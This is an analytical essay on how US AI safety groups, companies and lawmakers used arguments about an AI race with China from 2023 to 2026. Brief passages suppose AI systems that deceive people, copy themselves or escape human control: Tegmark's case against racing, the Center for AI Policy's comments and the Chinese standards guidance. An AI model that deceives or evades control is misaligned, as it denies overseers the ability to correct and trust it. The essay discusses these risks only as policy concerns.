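In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety warned of extinction from AI without mentioning China. By February 2025, sixteen months after Politico's first investigation, its advocacy arm was recommending limits on chip exports as a safety measure. The change was smaller than it first appears, but no other group funded by effective altruists is known to have changed its public argument as clearly since the investigation.

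### Two advocacy groups in February 2025

In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* quoted reactions from American safety groups. Varun Krovi, executive director of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, said that chip export controls and federal support for domestic chipmaking would improve safety, and called them "concrete steps" that "align with the administration's commitment to innovation". Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, which has no known Open Philanthropy grant, mentioned both a "strategic advantage over China" and preventing catastrophic risks.

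Colson's remark is close to grade two of China-competition language, defending a safety measure because it keeps the United States ahead. Krovi's is harder to grade because his quoted words don't mention China and he argued that restricting chips makes AI safer, as Saif Khan had argued at CSET in 2021. Still, export controls mainly target China, so the Action Fund had gone from silence to supporting a policy that slows China down.

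Safety researchers, China hawks and protectionists all support the controls for different reasons, as *Export Controls Are AI Safety* points out, and outsiders can easily take the policy for a purely political one. Krovi made that more likely by appealing to the new administration's priorities, but he made clear that he was trying to persuade the administration, not the group's critics. He was probably not speaking for a current grantee, since Open Philanthropy's last known payment to the centre was the exit grant of October 2023.

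The Center for AI Policy reacted differently in the same week. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), it accepted that American policymakers were worried about China "catching up", and it thought that some people now associated "safety" with emotional harm, a partisan subject. But it argued that "security" usually implies an attacker, and that an institute that studied only attackers would miss AI systems that fail or deceive people on their own. The group compared this to worrying about the pilot and ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. It advised against wasting time on the name, as long as the American institute kept studying both kinds of danger.

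That is grade one at most, and it comes from a group that openly lobbied Congress and had strong reason to please Republicans. The group launched in June 2023, so there is little earlier text to compare.

Lobbying filings list subjects but not the arguments made about them, so a lobbyist could have brought up China at every meeting without it appearing in the filings.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made a longer argument about China in the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. He wrote it with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a company with large Pentagon contracts. Transformer reported that just after President Trump's inauguration that January, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

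The paper he wrote with Hendrycks took a different position. Its best-known proposal was "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage any country's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) compared this with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. The proposal treats China as a dangerous rival, but it also gives America a reason not to race for a monopoly, because the threat of sabotage applies equally to both countries.

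### RAND and the "entente" strategy

RAND had already reached grade two by June 2023, when its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told Congress that safety could give American AI companies an edge. He went somewhat further in December 2024, when *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar et al., 2024), a paper he co-wrote with Schmidt, urged the United States to work with allies to "secure democratic advantage in the domain of frontier AI". Matheny's testimony had presented America's lead as a reason to adopt safety standards, but the paper made the lead itself the aim. This is a step toward grade three, although having an advantage is a weaker goal than reaching the most powerful AI first, and the paper's title emphasises defence.

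Two months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a much bolder plan in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He called it the "entente" strategy and credited it to a RAND draft. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, quotes the central passage, which describes a plan with these steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, builds more powerful AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
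2. It uses AI to gain "robust military superiority". Amodei called this the stick.
3. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy.
4. Its worst adversaries, increasingly isolated, find that they are better off accepting the same bargain than fighting.

Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would be permanently dominant. Transformer summarised the last step as authoritarian countries converting to liberal democracy, but in the passage Tegmark quotes, Amodei asks them only to "give up competing with democracies".

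The plan is clearly grade three, because the coalition has to get ahead before it can offer anyone a bargain. It is less clear whether the plan counts as a funded group's argument. Anthropic was never a grantee of Open Philanthropy, although Dustin Moskovitz had invested in the company and the foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, joined its staff in 2025. RAND was a grantee, but the document was a draft, not a published position, and there is no public evidence that the foundation's money paid for it. Tegmark nevertheless attributed the strategy to RAND as an institution.

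Amodei was citing the draft by October 2024, so somebody at RAND had probably started it before Senator Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September, and the letter is unlikely to have prompted it. Politico's stories came early enough to have influenced the draft, but they criticised RAND for its closeness to effective altruism and the White House, not for being soft on China.

RAND's researchers have since publicly disagreed about the AI race with China. In one paper, which RAND promoted in its newsletter, some of them argued that "at least some degree of cooperation" between Washington and Beijing would probably leave both better off, but would take deliberate diplomacy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work about as well as people) however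 its development goes. They wanted the United States to become more resilient and avoid strategic disaster, and said their plan was not a way to win the race or slow it.

Three months later, Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, presented resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy. This position is again grade two, much like Matheny's testimony three years earlier. If RAND's managers had wanted to protect the institution by talking about beating China, they would have had good reason to discourage Frelinger and Mueller's paper.

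Amodei changed his position more than anyone at RAND. In 2017 he warned against a race between the United States and China. Anthropic later hired Tarun Chhabra, who had gone from CSET to the White House. He told ChinaTalk that there was a "race to the frontier" and that the company emphasised export controls because "hardware is our advantage for the next several years".

In 2026 Anthropic published a document known as "2028". In it, according to Jones (2026), the company asked the government to tighten the chip controls, promote exports of American AI, and disrupt "distillation attacks", in which rivals use a model's answers to train their own. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argued that the company's position was incoherent because controlling the release of dangerous models would need China's cooperation. That criticism is too strong, because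 a government can restrict chips now and negotiate later, though the restrictions may make negotiating harder.

Unlike a think tank, Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because Chinese companies compete with it. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026) accused both Anthropic and "affiliated individuals and groups" of having long lobbied for strict controls. Jacobin had made the same complaint about the network in May 2023, so its account does not fit a theory that the backlash changed the groups' position.

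| Organisation | Tie to Open Philanthropy | Before October 2023 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Grantee | Grade two | Between two and three in Matheny's 2024 paper; two in Jackson's; other papers favour cooperation or decline to race |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Centre was a grantee until the exit grant of October 2023 | None known | Support for chip controls; grade one in Hendrycks's deterrence paper |
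| Center for AI Policy | No known grant | Almost no record | Grade one |
| Horizon | Grantee | None known | None known |
| Anthropic | Not a grantee; Moskovitz invested | Amodei's warning against a race | Grade three in Amodei's 2024 essay |

Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it does not take policy positions. The table omits CSET, GovAI and the Center for a New American Security because they were already writing about rivalry with China before the backlash. Another quotation from any of them would prove little unless it received a higher grade than their earlier statements.

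### What insiders said about motive

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was "an open secret in DC" that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. If she is right, these groups had a reason to use the word whether or not anyone was attacking them.

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, says in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that politicians in 2023 knew they understood little about AI, so experts who could explain it had some freedom to add their own policy proposals. Safety advocates appealed to conservatives on national security and to liberals on reining in large technology companies.

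Leicht did not name any group or say in which months of 2023 this happened. But Matheny's June testimony and the criticism that some safety advocates were already too hawkish both fit his description. If Leicht is right, the national security argument was part of the original pitch.

Leicht thought the approach had stopped working by the time Vance spoke in Paris. Republicans had come to regard AI safety as Biden-era regulation, and aides could look up whether an expert had supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. Some advocates were talking about "learning to speak Republican" and calling their work AI security. Leicht expected politicians to recognize this as rebranding. Somebody in Congress would ask how the proposals of "Paulus, head of AI security" differed from those of "Saulus, head of AI safety", and "security sounds great to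 Republicans" would be a poor answer.

He did not object to the new name if the agenda changed first, and he wanted to know which of their 2023 proposals advocates would give up. Many advocates had worried that treating AI as a security matter would contribute to a race. He doubted that a group could keep that worry and still present itself convincingly as a security group. He wrote that adding "secure datacenters and hawkish export controls" to the existing platform had not removed its political baggage.

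That last remark is the best testimony that some advocates took up export controls partly for political reasons, but it is one writer's reading of other people's motives. He attributed the baggage to Biden and SB 1047, and did not mention Politico's investigations or Cruz's letters.

One reader of Leicht's post saw a parallel with the scientists who campaigned against nuclear testing in the 1950s. According to a history the reader quoted, the scientists found that to influence policy "they had to uphold, rather than question, the nuclear deterrent". People who want to restrain a weapon may have to accept the rivalry behind it before officials will listen, even if no newspaper has criticised them.

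No insider is known to have named the press reports or the congressional letters as a reason for talking more about China. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy came closest. He said hostile coverage had changed how his staff dealt with journalists, but he attributed the "Republican-friendly" changes in his model bill to Republicans' preferences. The lack of such an admission is only weak evidence that the criticism did not prompt the shift, because a group that changed its argument to escape criticism would have little reason to say so.

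### "Situational Awareness" and the case against racing

The best-known grade-three text of these years was Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness", which he published in June 2024 with no known grant from Open Philanthropy. He called for a vast build-out of computing and energy because he thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise its importance soon. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer put its size at more than $1.5 billion. He now has a large financial interest in the build-out he recommended, though a fund launched after the essay doesn't show that he wrote it for profit.

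Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, attacked Amodei and Aschenbrenner together in October 2024. In an arms race, he wrote, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He called the race to AGI a "suicide race", because both sides lose if either one finishes it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
2. If America races, China will almost certainly race too.
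3. Both will then neglect safety in order to win.
4. So the likely winner is a machine that neither government controls.

Tegmark pointed out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accepted that advanced AI might escape human control. They disagreed with him about whether developers would prevent this, and his argument depends mostly on that question. If developers found a reliable method of control in time, being first would bring a real advantage.

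Tegmark wanted the United States and China to keep developing "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular goals, such as designing medicines. Each government would set safety standards for its own reasons, as governments do for drugs and aircraft, and would keep AGI off the market until its makers could give numerical guarantees of safety. He expected the two countries to coordinate once both had standards. But each would still have to trust that the other was not building AGI in secret, which is harder than comparing drug rules.

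A commenter on his post identified the two sides' main disagreement, which is whether losing control of AI is more likely than permanent authoritarian rule. People who fear losing control usually think it is. The commenter guessed that Amodei believed the opposite, with perhaps a 5 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe and a 50 to 75 percent chance of lasting authoritarianism if nobody acted to prevent it. Racing makes sense only if it reduces the danger from authoritarian rule by more than it increases the danger of losing control, so two people who both take catastrophic risk seriously could disagree about racing because they estimate these dangers differently.

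Scott Alexander, a blogger and AI safety advocate, took a position between these two. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimated that America had ten times China's computing power. He also estimated that the safety tests in current bills might add 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and that outside audits and chip tracking might add another 1 percent. With these added costs, an American company could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times as large.

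He compared this with projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were smuggled, ten times as much with smuggling, and about twice as much if sales of advanced chips were allowed. On these figures, anyone worried about China should care far more about chips than safety tests. His estimate does not cover a rule that held back a model for months, and he accepted that stricter regulation might one day slow America down.

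Alexander also argued that safety rules could help America, since better security at data centres would keep out Chinese spies. That argument is grade two, but he went further, writing that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China". In a footnote, he said he accepted the idea of a race only for the sake of argument.

As evidence of good faith, he cited a recent Washington Examiner article that had linked effective altruists to some of the strongest bills for preserving America's lead in AI. He apparently meant the article about Horizon, which readers could easily have taken as an accusation. Here a safety advocate did use critical coverage to make an argument about China, but he was answering the charge that safety rules would make America lose the AI race, and he gave no sign that the article had changed his mind.

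Other people in or near the movement rejected the race argument before and after the backlash. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the technology's future, published "AI is not an arms race" in TIME in May 2023. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cited her article and made a similar case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They warned that a country that raced might lose to its rival, start a war, or lose control of AI. They also thought that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so America might provoke the race it feared.

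In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) looked for common ground between the two countries. They searched in Chinese for phrases such as "existential risk" and collected public statements by officials and leading scientists in both countries. Some in each country feared that AI could escape human control. A Chinese standards body had told companies to be cautious with models that could deceive people or copy themselves. Wasil was at Georgetown University, which houses CSET, but the paper does not list CSET as an affiliation.

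The two researchers collected only statements that acknowledged such dangers, so their collection cannot show how common the concern is. In that collection, the Chinese body listed content that "violates core Socialist values" among the main security risks. Americans would not want that in a shared definition of safety, which is an obstacle to any agreement.

Some effective altruists who opposed racing to superintelligence thought they had lost the argument within the movement. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the movement's forum, concluded "with dismay" that most of the movement's money and influence favoured racing to superintelligence "safely". Its writer no longer identified as an effective altruist for this reason. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that opponents of racing did not feel that the movement's funders were on their side.

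### Who promoted the race, according to a 2026 study

"When the chips are down", an unpublished paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim dated 28 April 2026, examines who had spread the idea of an AI race with China. Liu described the work in Transformer, which Hashim edits. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist.

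According to Liu, they traced the argument through what companies, investors and officials had said about China since 2017 in advertisements, policy papers and congressional testimony. They compared these statements with the contracts, investments and government jobs of those involved. This can show who used the argument and what they stood to gain, but it is weaker evidence of motive. Liu acknowledged that some advocates sincerely believed in the danger.

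The technology industry plays the largest part in her account. Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government. One official later decided this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website saying that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

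Companies mostly used the race to oppose regulation, while Matheny and Alexander used it to defend safety measures.

Liu also questioned whether China was in the race that Americans described. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI across the economy. The government had made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would have to. Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI, but with much less money. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that goes further, calling the race for global dominance "a fiction" in its origins and saying that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

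In the part of her article about the Biden years, Liu listed the funded groups CSET and RAND, together with Schmidt and his Special Competitive Studies Project, among those who "appear to have shaped" the administration's thinking. She also noted that Open Philanthropy had paid for the Horizon fellowship. Including the funder's own grantees counts in the article's favour, although a sceptic could reply that it blames the companies far more.

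Liu's evidence about these groups mostly concerns funding and careers. She connects them to only one text from after October 2023, the RAND draft behind Amodei's "entente", and she doesn't count how often CSET or RAND wrote about a race before and after that date.

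## Other explanations for the China language, and whether it gave protection

In March 2023, more than six months before Politico's first investigation, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota was already objecting to a slowdown in American AI because of China. Advocates who wanted his support had to address that objection regardless of what the press wrote about their donors. Some safety advocates may also have believed what they said about China. Events other than the backlash could also have led them to talk about it more. Companies lobbied hard against regulation in 2024, Republicans won that November's election, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones.

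### What each explanation predicts

Several of these causes overlap in time, so dates alone aren't enough to tell them apart. They differ more in which groups they should have affected, and in which audiences those groups were addressing when the effect appeared.

| Explanation | Which groups should change | When | With which audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on their funding | Groups that shared the criticised donor, above all those the press named | After October 2023 | Journalists, and the members of Congress who wrote letters |
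| Lawmakers' existing views | Any group that wants something from Congress, whoever funds it | From its first dealings with Congress, even before October 2023 | Congress, much more than state voters or other researchers |
| Industry lobbying | Groups defending a rule that companies oppose | From spring 2024, most of all during the fight over California's SB 1047 | Whoever is deciding on the rule |
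| Republican victory | Groups that lobby the federal government | After November 2024, or a little earlier if they expected it | Republicans and the White House |
| DeepSeek's model | Nearly everyone in AI policy, including companies | After 20 January 2025 | All audiences |
| Sincere belief | People who think AI will decide which countries are powerful | Whenever their view of AI or of China changes | All audiences, including those that dislike the argument |

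The most useful comparison is between groups with different donors. If attacks on Open Philanthropy's money caused the shift to China language, its grantees should have changed their language more than groups it never funded.

### What lawmakers already wanted to hear

In March 2023 Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others called for a pause of at least six months in training models more advanced than GPT-4. Rounds, who led the Senate's AI caucus, replied that without evidence that China would pause too, America might end up at a "six months to a year disadvantage", according to Fox News' *Musk's push to halt AI development makes no sense*. Representative Jay Obernolte agreed that adversaries would carry on. At a Senate hearing the next month, Rounds again opposed a pause and several witnesses warned that one would help China, Fox News reported. Jason Matheny of RAND called for licensing at the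 same hearing, where people were already worried about losing America's lead. By June he was telling a House committee that safety could help America keep its lead.

Democrats had the same concern. Chuck Schumer told reporters after the last of his AI forums, on 6 December 2023, that China was the only country that "would compete with the U.S." (FedScoop, *With AI development, Schumer says U.S. needs to hold competitive edge*). Rounds said that day that Europe's new AI law would drive developers to the United States, and that Congress should not in turn "chase AI development to our adversaries" (Axios, *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023).

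He kept to this view. ABC 17 News reported that he said at Davos in January 2024 that tighter chip controls had given America "a few more months", and that he measured its lead over rivals in months. The Ripon Society's *Rounds Details Urgent AI Competition with China* (2025) gives his message as "We cannot lose this race". Experts who briefed him in 2023 and in 2025 therefore faced much the same question.

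If lawmakers' views led the Center for AI Safety to talk about China, it should have started once it began asking Congress for things, which is roughly what happened. Its Action Fund registered to lobby only in September 2023. Congress already cared about China that May, when the centre published its statement on extinction without mentioning the country, so lawmakers' concern can't by itself explain the change. But that statement was for the whole world, and Chinese scientists signed it.

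### The industry campaign of 2024

In May 2024 Brendan Bordelon, who had written Politico's investigations of the funded groups, reported that IBM and Meta were leading a loose lobbying campaign on the other side. It also included the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its members presented AI as a business opportunity more than an existential danger, and argued that strict safety rules would give away America's lead to China.

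Bordelon thought the campaign had already made important lawmakers less worried. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI, now said he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. Obernolte said his colleagues had become more realistic and no longer expected "an army of evil robots". Obernolte had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, but he had opposed a pause a year earlier, so they may only have strengthened a view he already held. Lieu is the better example of a change of mind, though he could have started asking about specific harms without a lobbyist's help.

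The China argument was used most forcefully in California, against State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to test it, guard against catastrophic misuse and be able to shut it down. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Anjney Midha (2024), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the bill "almost an asymmetric warfare against ourselves" while America's adversaries sped ahead. His firm had invested in nearly 100 AI companies. It also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the firm's campaign.

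Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the case at length in a letter to Wiener that August. On China, it amounts to this:

1. Chinese companies are quickly catching up with the best American models.
2. The bill would burden American developers, including start-ups, because many of them spend more than $100 million or build on larger models.
3. Some developers would leave California for other states or countries, China among them.
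4. So the bill would weaken America's lead at the worst possible time.

The third step is the weakest. A company that moved from San Francisco to Texas would still be American, and few American companies were likely to move to China to escape a safety test. The firm also complained that the bill applied to developers with no connection to California, but said that developers could avoid it by leaving the state. Both claims could be true only if the courts struck down the bill's reach beyond California. The firm's worry about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, was more serious because their makers can't control what others do with them, though Chinese developers can download those models too.

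OpenAI (2024) used China differently, to argue for federal rather than state rules. In its letter opposing the bill, it endorsed federal rules and a bill in Congress to support the AI Safety Institute, and said that a single national framework would help America keep its advantage over "countries like China". OpenAI's later *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* added that Chinese developers were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from a patchwork of them. Those developers would be just as unlikely to obey a federal law, so only the burden of following many different rules is an argument against state laws in particular.

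Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. It's hard to say how much arguments about China influenced his decision, because opponents had many others. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists fears for small developers, objections to a state legislating on national security, and complaints that the bill neglected disinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Deborah Raji had made much the same complaint about neglected harms in 2023, but she was calling for more regulation. Zoe Lofgren, who had signed the House Science Committee's letter to NIST, also opposed the bill.

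Still, one of the main arguments against safety rules was now about China, and anyone who defended the rules needed an answer. They could reply that the rules were too small a burden to matter, or that safe products would help America win. Either way, they would have been talking about China even if nobody had ever attacked their donors. Their opponents rarely said whether a rule would be a small nuisance or would make America lose the race outright, so a careful reply had to cover both.

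Wiener answered the national-security objection by citing two former defence officials, Jack Shanahan and Andrew Weber (Payment Expert, *CA Senator defends 'highly reasonable' SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns*, 2024). Shanahan, a retired general, was also an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, one of the funded groups.

The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, the group that changed its public argument most clearly, was one of the bill's sponsors and had just spent months hearing that the bill would help China. Its support for chip controls the following February could have come from that fight as easily as from Politico's coverage.

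But another sponsor, the youth group Encode Justice, did not discuss China when its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, defended the bill to Californians in CalMatters. His article, *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point* (2024), dismissed the claim that companies would leave the state and cited a poll in which 82 percent of voters supported the bill's main provisions. If opponents' use of China were enough to make advocates discuss it, he should have done so here. One article is a small sample, but it fits the idea that advocates choose arguments for their audience, since a California voter has less reason than a senator to think about China.

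### The election and DeepSeek

Donald Trump's victory gave every group lobbying in Washington a reason to find arguments Republicans liked. Some groups may have started months before the vote because they thought he might win. By the summer of 2024, people at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, had drafted an executive order on AI that called for defence "Manhattan Projects" and for protecting AI systems from foreign adversaries.

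The election better explains why the Center for AI Policy revised its bill and why safety groups used Republican lobbyists than why those groups first invoked China. Matheny had made his case 17 months before the vote, and the "entente" plan that Dario Amodei credited to a RAND draft appeared in October 2024, the month before it.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order, so the effects of the two events are almost impossible to separate. R1 was close to the best American models of its kind, and people used it to argue for policies they already wanted. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut most ties between American and Chinese AI research, and on 3 February he and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren asked the incoming commerce secretary to "update and enforce our export controls", according to Inside Global Tech's *Senator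 Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, concluded that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order because it had "hamstrung American AI companies", as Transformer reported.

Vice President J.D. Vance spoke in Paris eight days after Hawley and Warren's letter. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and promised to keep America in the lead (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also said the administration would stop "hostile foreign adversaries" from using AI for censorship and surveillance (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). In March 2023, as a new senator, he had told Fox News that if Musk and Wozniak were urging caution, "I'm inclined to agree with them". By 2025, safety advocates who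 had counted on Republicans like him in 2023 needed a different argument.

Within days, Axios reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss many of the AI Safety Institute's recently hired staff. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that losing technical employees would "gravely undermine our ability to ensure America leads in AI". This is effectively grade two China-competition language, though it doesn't mention China, and it comes from a group that had received money on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. A former Commerce Department official made much the same argument in the article, so Carson's wording may have had more to do with what people thought would persuade the administration than with his donors.

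In May two of Congress's China hawks, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025), asked the Commerce Department to give the institute new work testing Chinese models, comparing them with American ones and helping companies prevent theft. They cited DeepSeek and wanted "enduring U.S. dominance in frontier AI development". They also asked what resources the institute needed, so they were clearly trying to expand it.

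The following month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a turn from reducing long-term risks toward speed and global competitiveness. That describes the administration's priorities well, but Obernolte had also left "safety" out of the name in his 2024 bill, before Trump was elected. The committee's letter may have helped the institute survive, but so may the AI companies, which had their own reasons to want a federal body that understood their models.

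### Sincere belief

Believing that AI could be catastrophic can itself lead someone to worry about China. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that people who expect more from AI should also care more about free countries developing it first. Someone who expects only a better search engine has much less reason to care who builds it. On this view, effective altruists worry about both extinction and Chinese power because they expect AI to be powerful, and no outside pressure is needed to explain why they discuss both.

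Sincere belief can explain almost any pattern of statements. It is easier to test when a statement could hurt the speaker. By 2025 supporting chip controls could hurt a group, because Sacks thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Nvidia called the controls "misguided". A group that talked about China only to please the White House had a reason to stop supporting the controls once it knew Sacks's view. Anthropic was still asking for tighter controls in 2026, which is evidence that it was sincere, though it also had a commercial motive because it competed with Chinese companies.

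Arguing against exaggerated fears of China is also evidence of conviction. In 2023, Helen Toner and Dewey Murdick of CSET told Americans that they were overrating China's AI, even though an alarming message would have been easier to promote. People can also be both sincere and tactical. Someone who has always worried about both extinction and Chinese power can choose to mention only Chinese power to a Republican senator.

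### The attacks after 2024

RAND is a good test of whether China language protected anyone, because it had argued since 2023 that safety would help America keep its lead. Fox News and the Washington Examiner still ran critical articles about Matheny in 2025 and 2026, and the Examiner even treated Horizon fellows' work on export controls as a reason for suspicion. RAND's arguments about China did not stop the criticism, though an organization so large and prominent would have attracted some attention in any case.

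The criticism had also changed. In 2023 critics mostly said that the network served large AI companies and distracted Congress from present harms, but by 2026 many were saying that it would make America lose to China. Nathan Leamer told the New York Post that "America will fall behind in the global AI race" if people kept promoting what he called "AI doomerism". The Post was covering the Bull Moose Project's report on the network around Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, an article on the technology blog Pixel Envy, quotes the Post's coverage and says that the Bull Moose Project counted $5.9 billion already spent and had a page on "the China connection". Pixel Envy found that page weak.

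The blog also noted that the Post had not told readers who paid for Leamer's group, Build American AI. The group belongs to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future in August 2025. One of its aims was to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", Transformer reported. Sludge (2026) put its funds at $125 million, much of it from Brockman. An agency working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's technology as a threat, according to a Wired report that Pixel Envy quotes. Critics had accused Open Philanthropy, which was on the other side of the debate, of hiding its influence in Congress.

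The super PACs also repeated one old accusation, that safety groups wanted rules that would favour Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026. Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public dislike of AI.

Talking about China offered little protection because both sides were already doing it, but they disagreed about how to win. Safety groups mostly wanted to keep advanced chips from China, while Sacks thought America would win when the world ran on its technology. Semafor reported that in January 2025 Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell warned Biden's officials that "draconian restrictions" on chip exports would cede ground to China. Someone who agreed with them would think that a safety group supporting strict chip controls was helping China, both by restraining American companies and by cutting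 them off from foreign markets.

We can't know how severe the attacks would have been if the groups had never mentioned China. The China language may also have won them allies without silencing any critics. Hawley, Warren and the leaders of the House China committee all supported policies that some safety groups wanted, such as stricter export controls or a stronger testing institute. But most of these politicians had their own reasons to worry about China, and there is little sign that they defended the groups from the attacks.

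By 2026 the safety side was also seeking protection through campaign spending. Spending on AI lobbying had reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), and Meta put $65 million into super PACs. Carson helped found Public First Action to support candidates who wanted AI safeguards, and promised that no official who backed them would "stand alone". The group had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. This support would probably help a candidate facing Leading the Future's advertisements more than a good argument about China would.

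### Republican allies who came for other reasons

In 2025 Congress considered banning states from regulating AI for ten years. Cruz supported the ban, and the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group, said that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead", but many Republicans opposed it. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how the Texas state senator Angela Paxton, a former teacher, objected because the ban would undo a new law protecting children. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but would not give up their power to protect their citizens. Steve Bannon complained that "tech bros" would escape regulation for a decade.

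The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to one. The margin overstates the opposition, because by then everyone knew the ban would fail and its supporters had little reason to vote for it. Some opponents were also defending the powers of the states more than AI safety. But the ban failed even though its supporters could use the China argument.

Other conservatives objected on religious grounds. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that evangelicals believed God had given people a special place that nothing else should take. Joe Allen, Bannon's associate, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind "blasphemous". Woolf wrote for Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, and several of the sources worked for groups that wanted more regulation. Their optimism about Republican support therefore deserves some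 skepticism, though the governors' letter and the Senate's vote are evidence of that support that doesn't rely on these sources.

Later coalitions were even broader. The Inquirer reported that Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed a declaration on keeping people in charge of AI and holding companies accountable. Labour unions also signed it. Many of these allies did not share the fear of extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships.

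That finding gave advocates a reason to talk about jobs and children, just as Rounds had given them a reason to talk about China. Humans First did this when it relaunched as a conservative group. For people mainly concerned about catastrophe, the danger is that allies will settle for rules on chatbots for children and lose interest in testing the most powerful models. Merve Hickok, who runs an AI fairness and accountability group, told the Inquirer that money from the opposing camps had polarised the field just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

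Public First Action used all these arguments at once. It supported Republicans through a committee called Defending Our Values and Democrats through one called Jobs and Democracy. Its co-founder Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, said in June 2026 that protecting children, defending American workers and keeping advanced technology from "adversaries like China" were not partisan issues.
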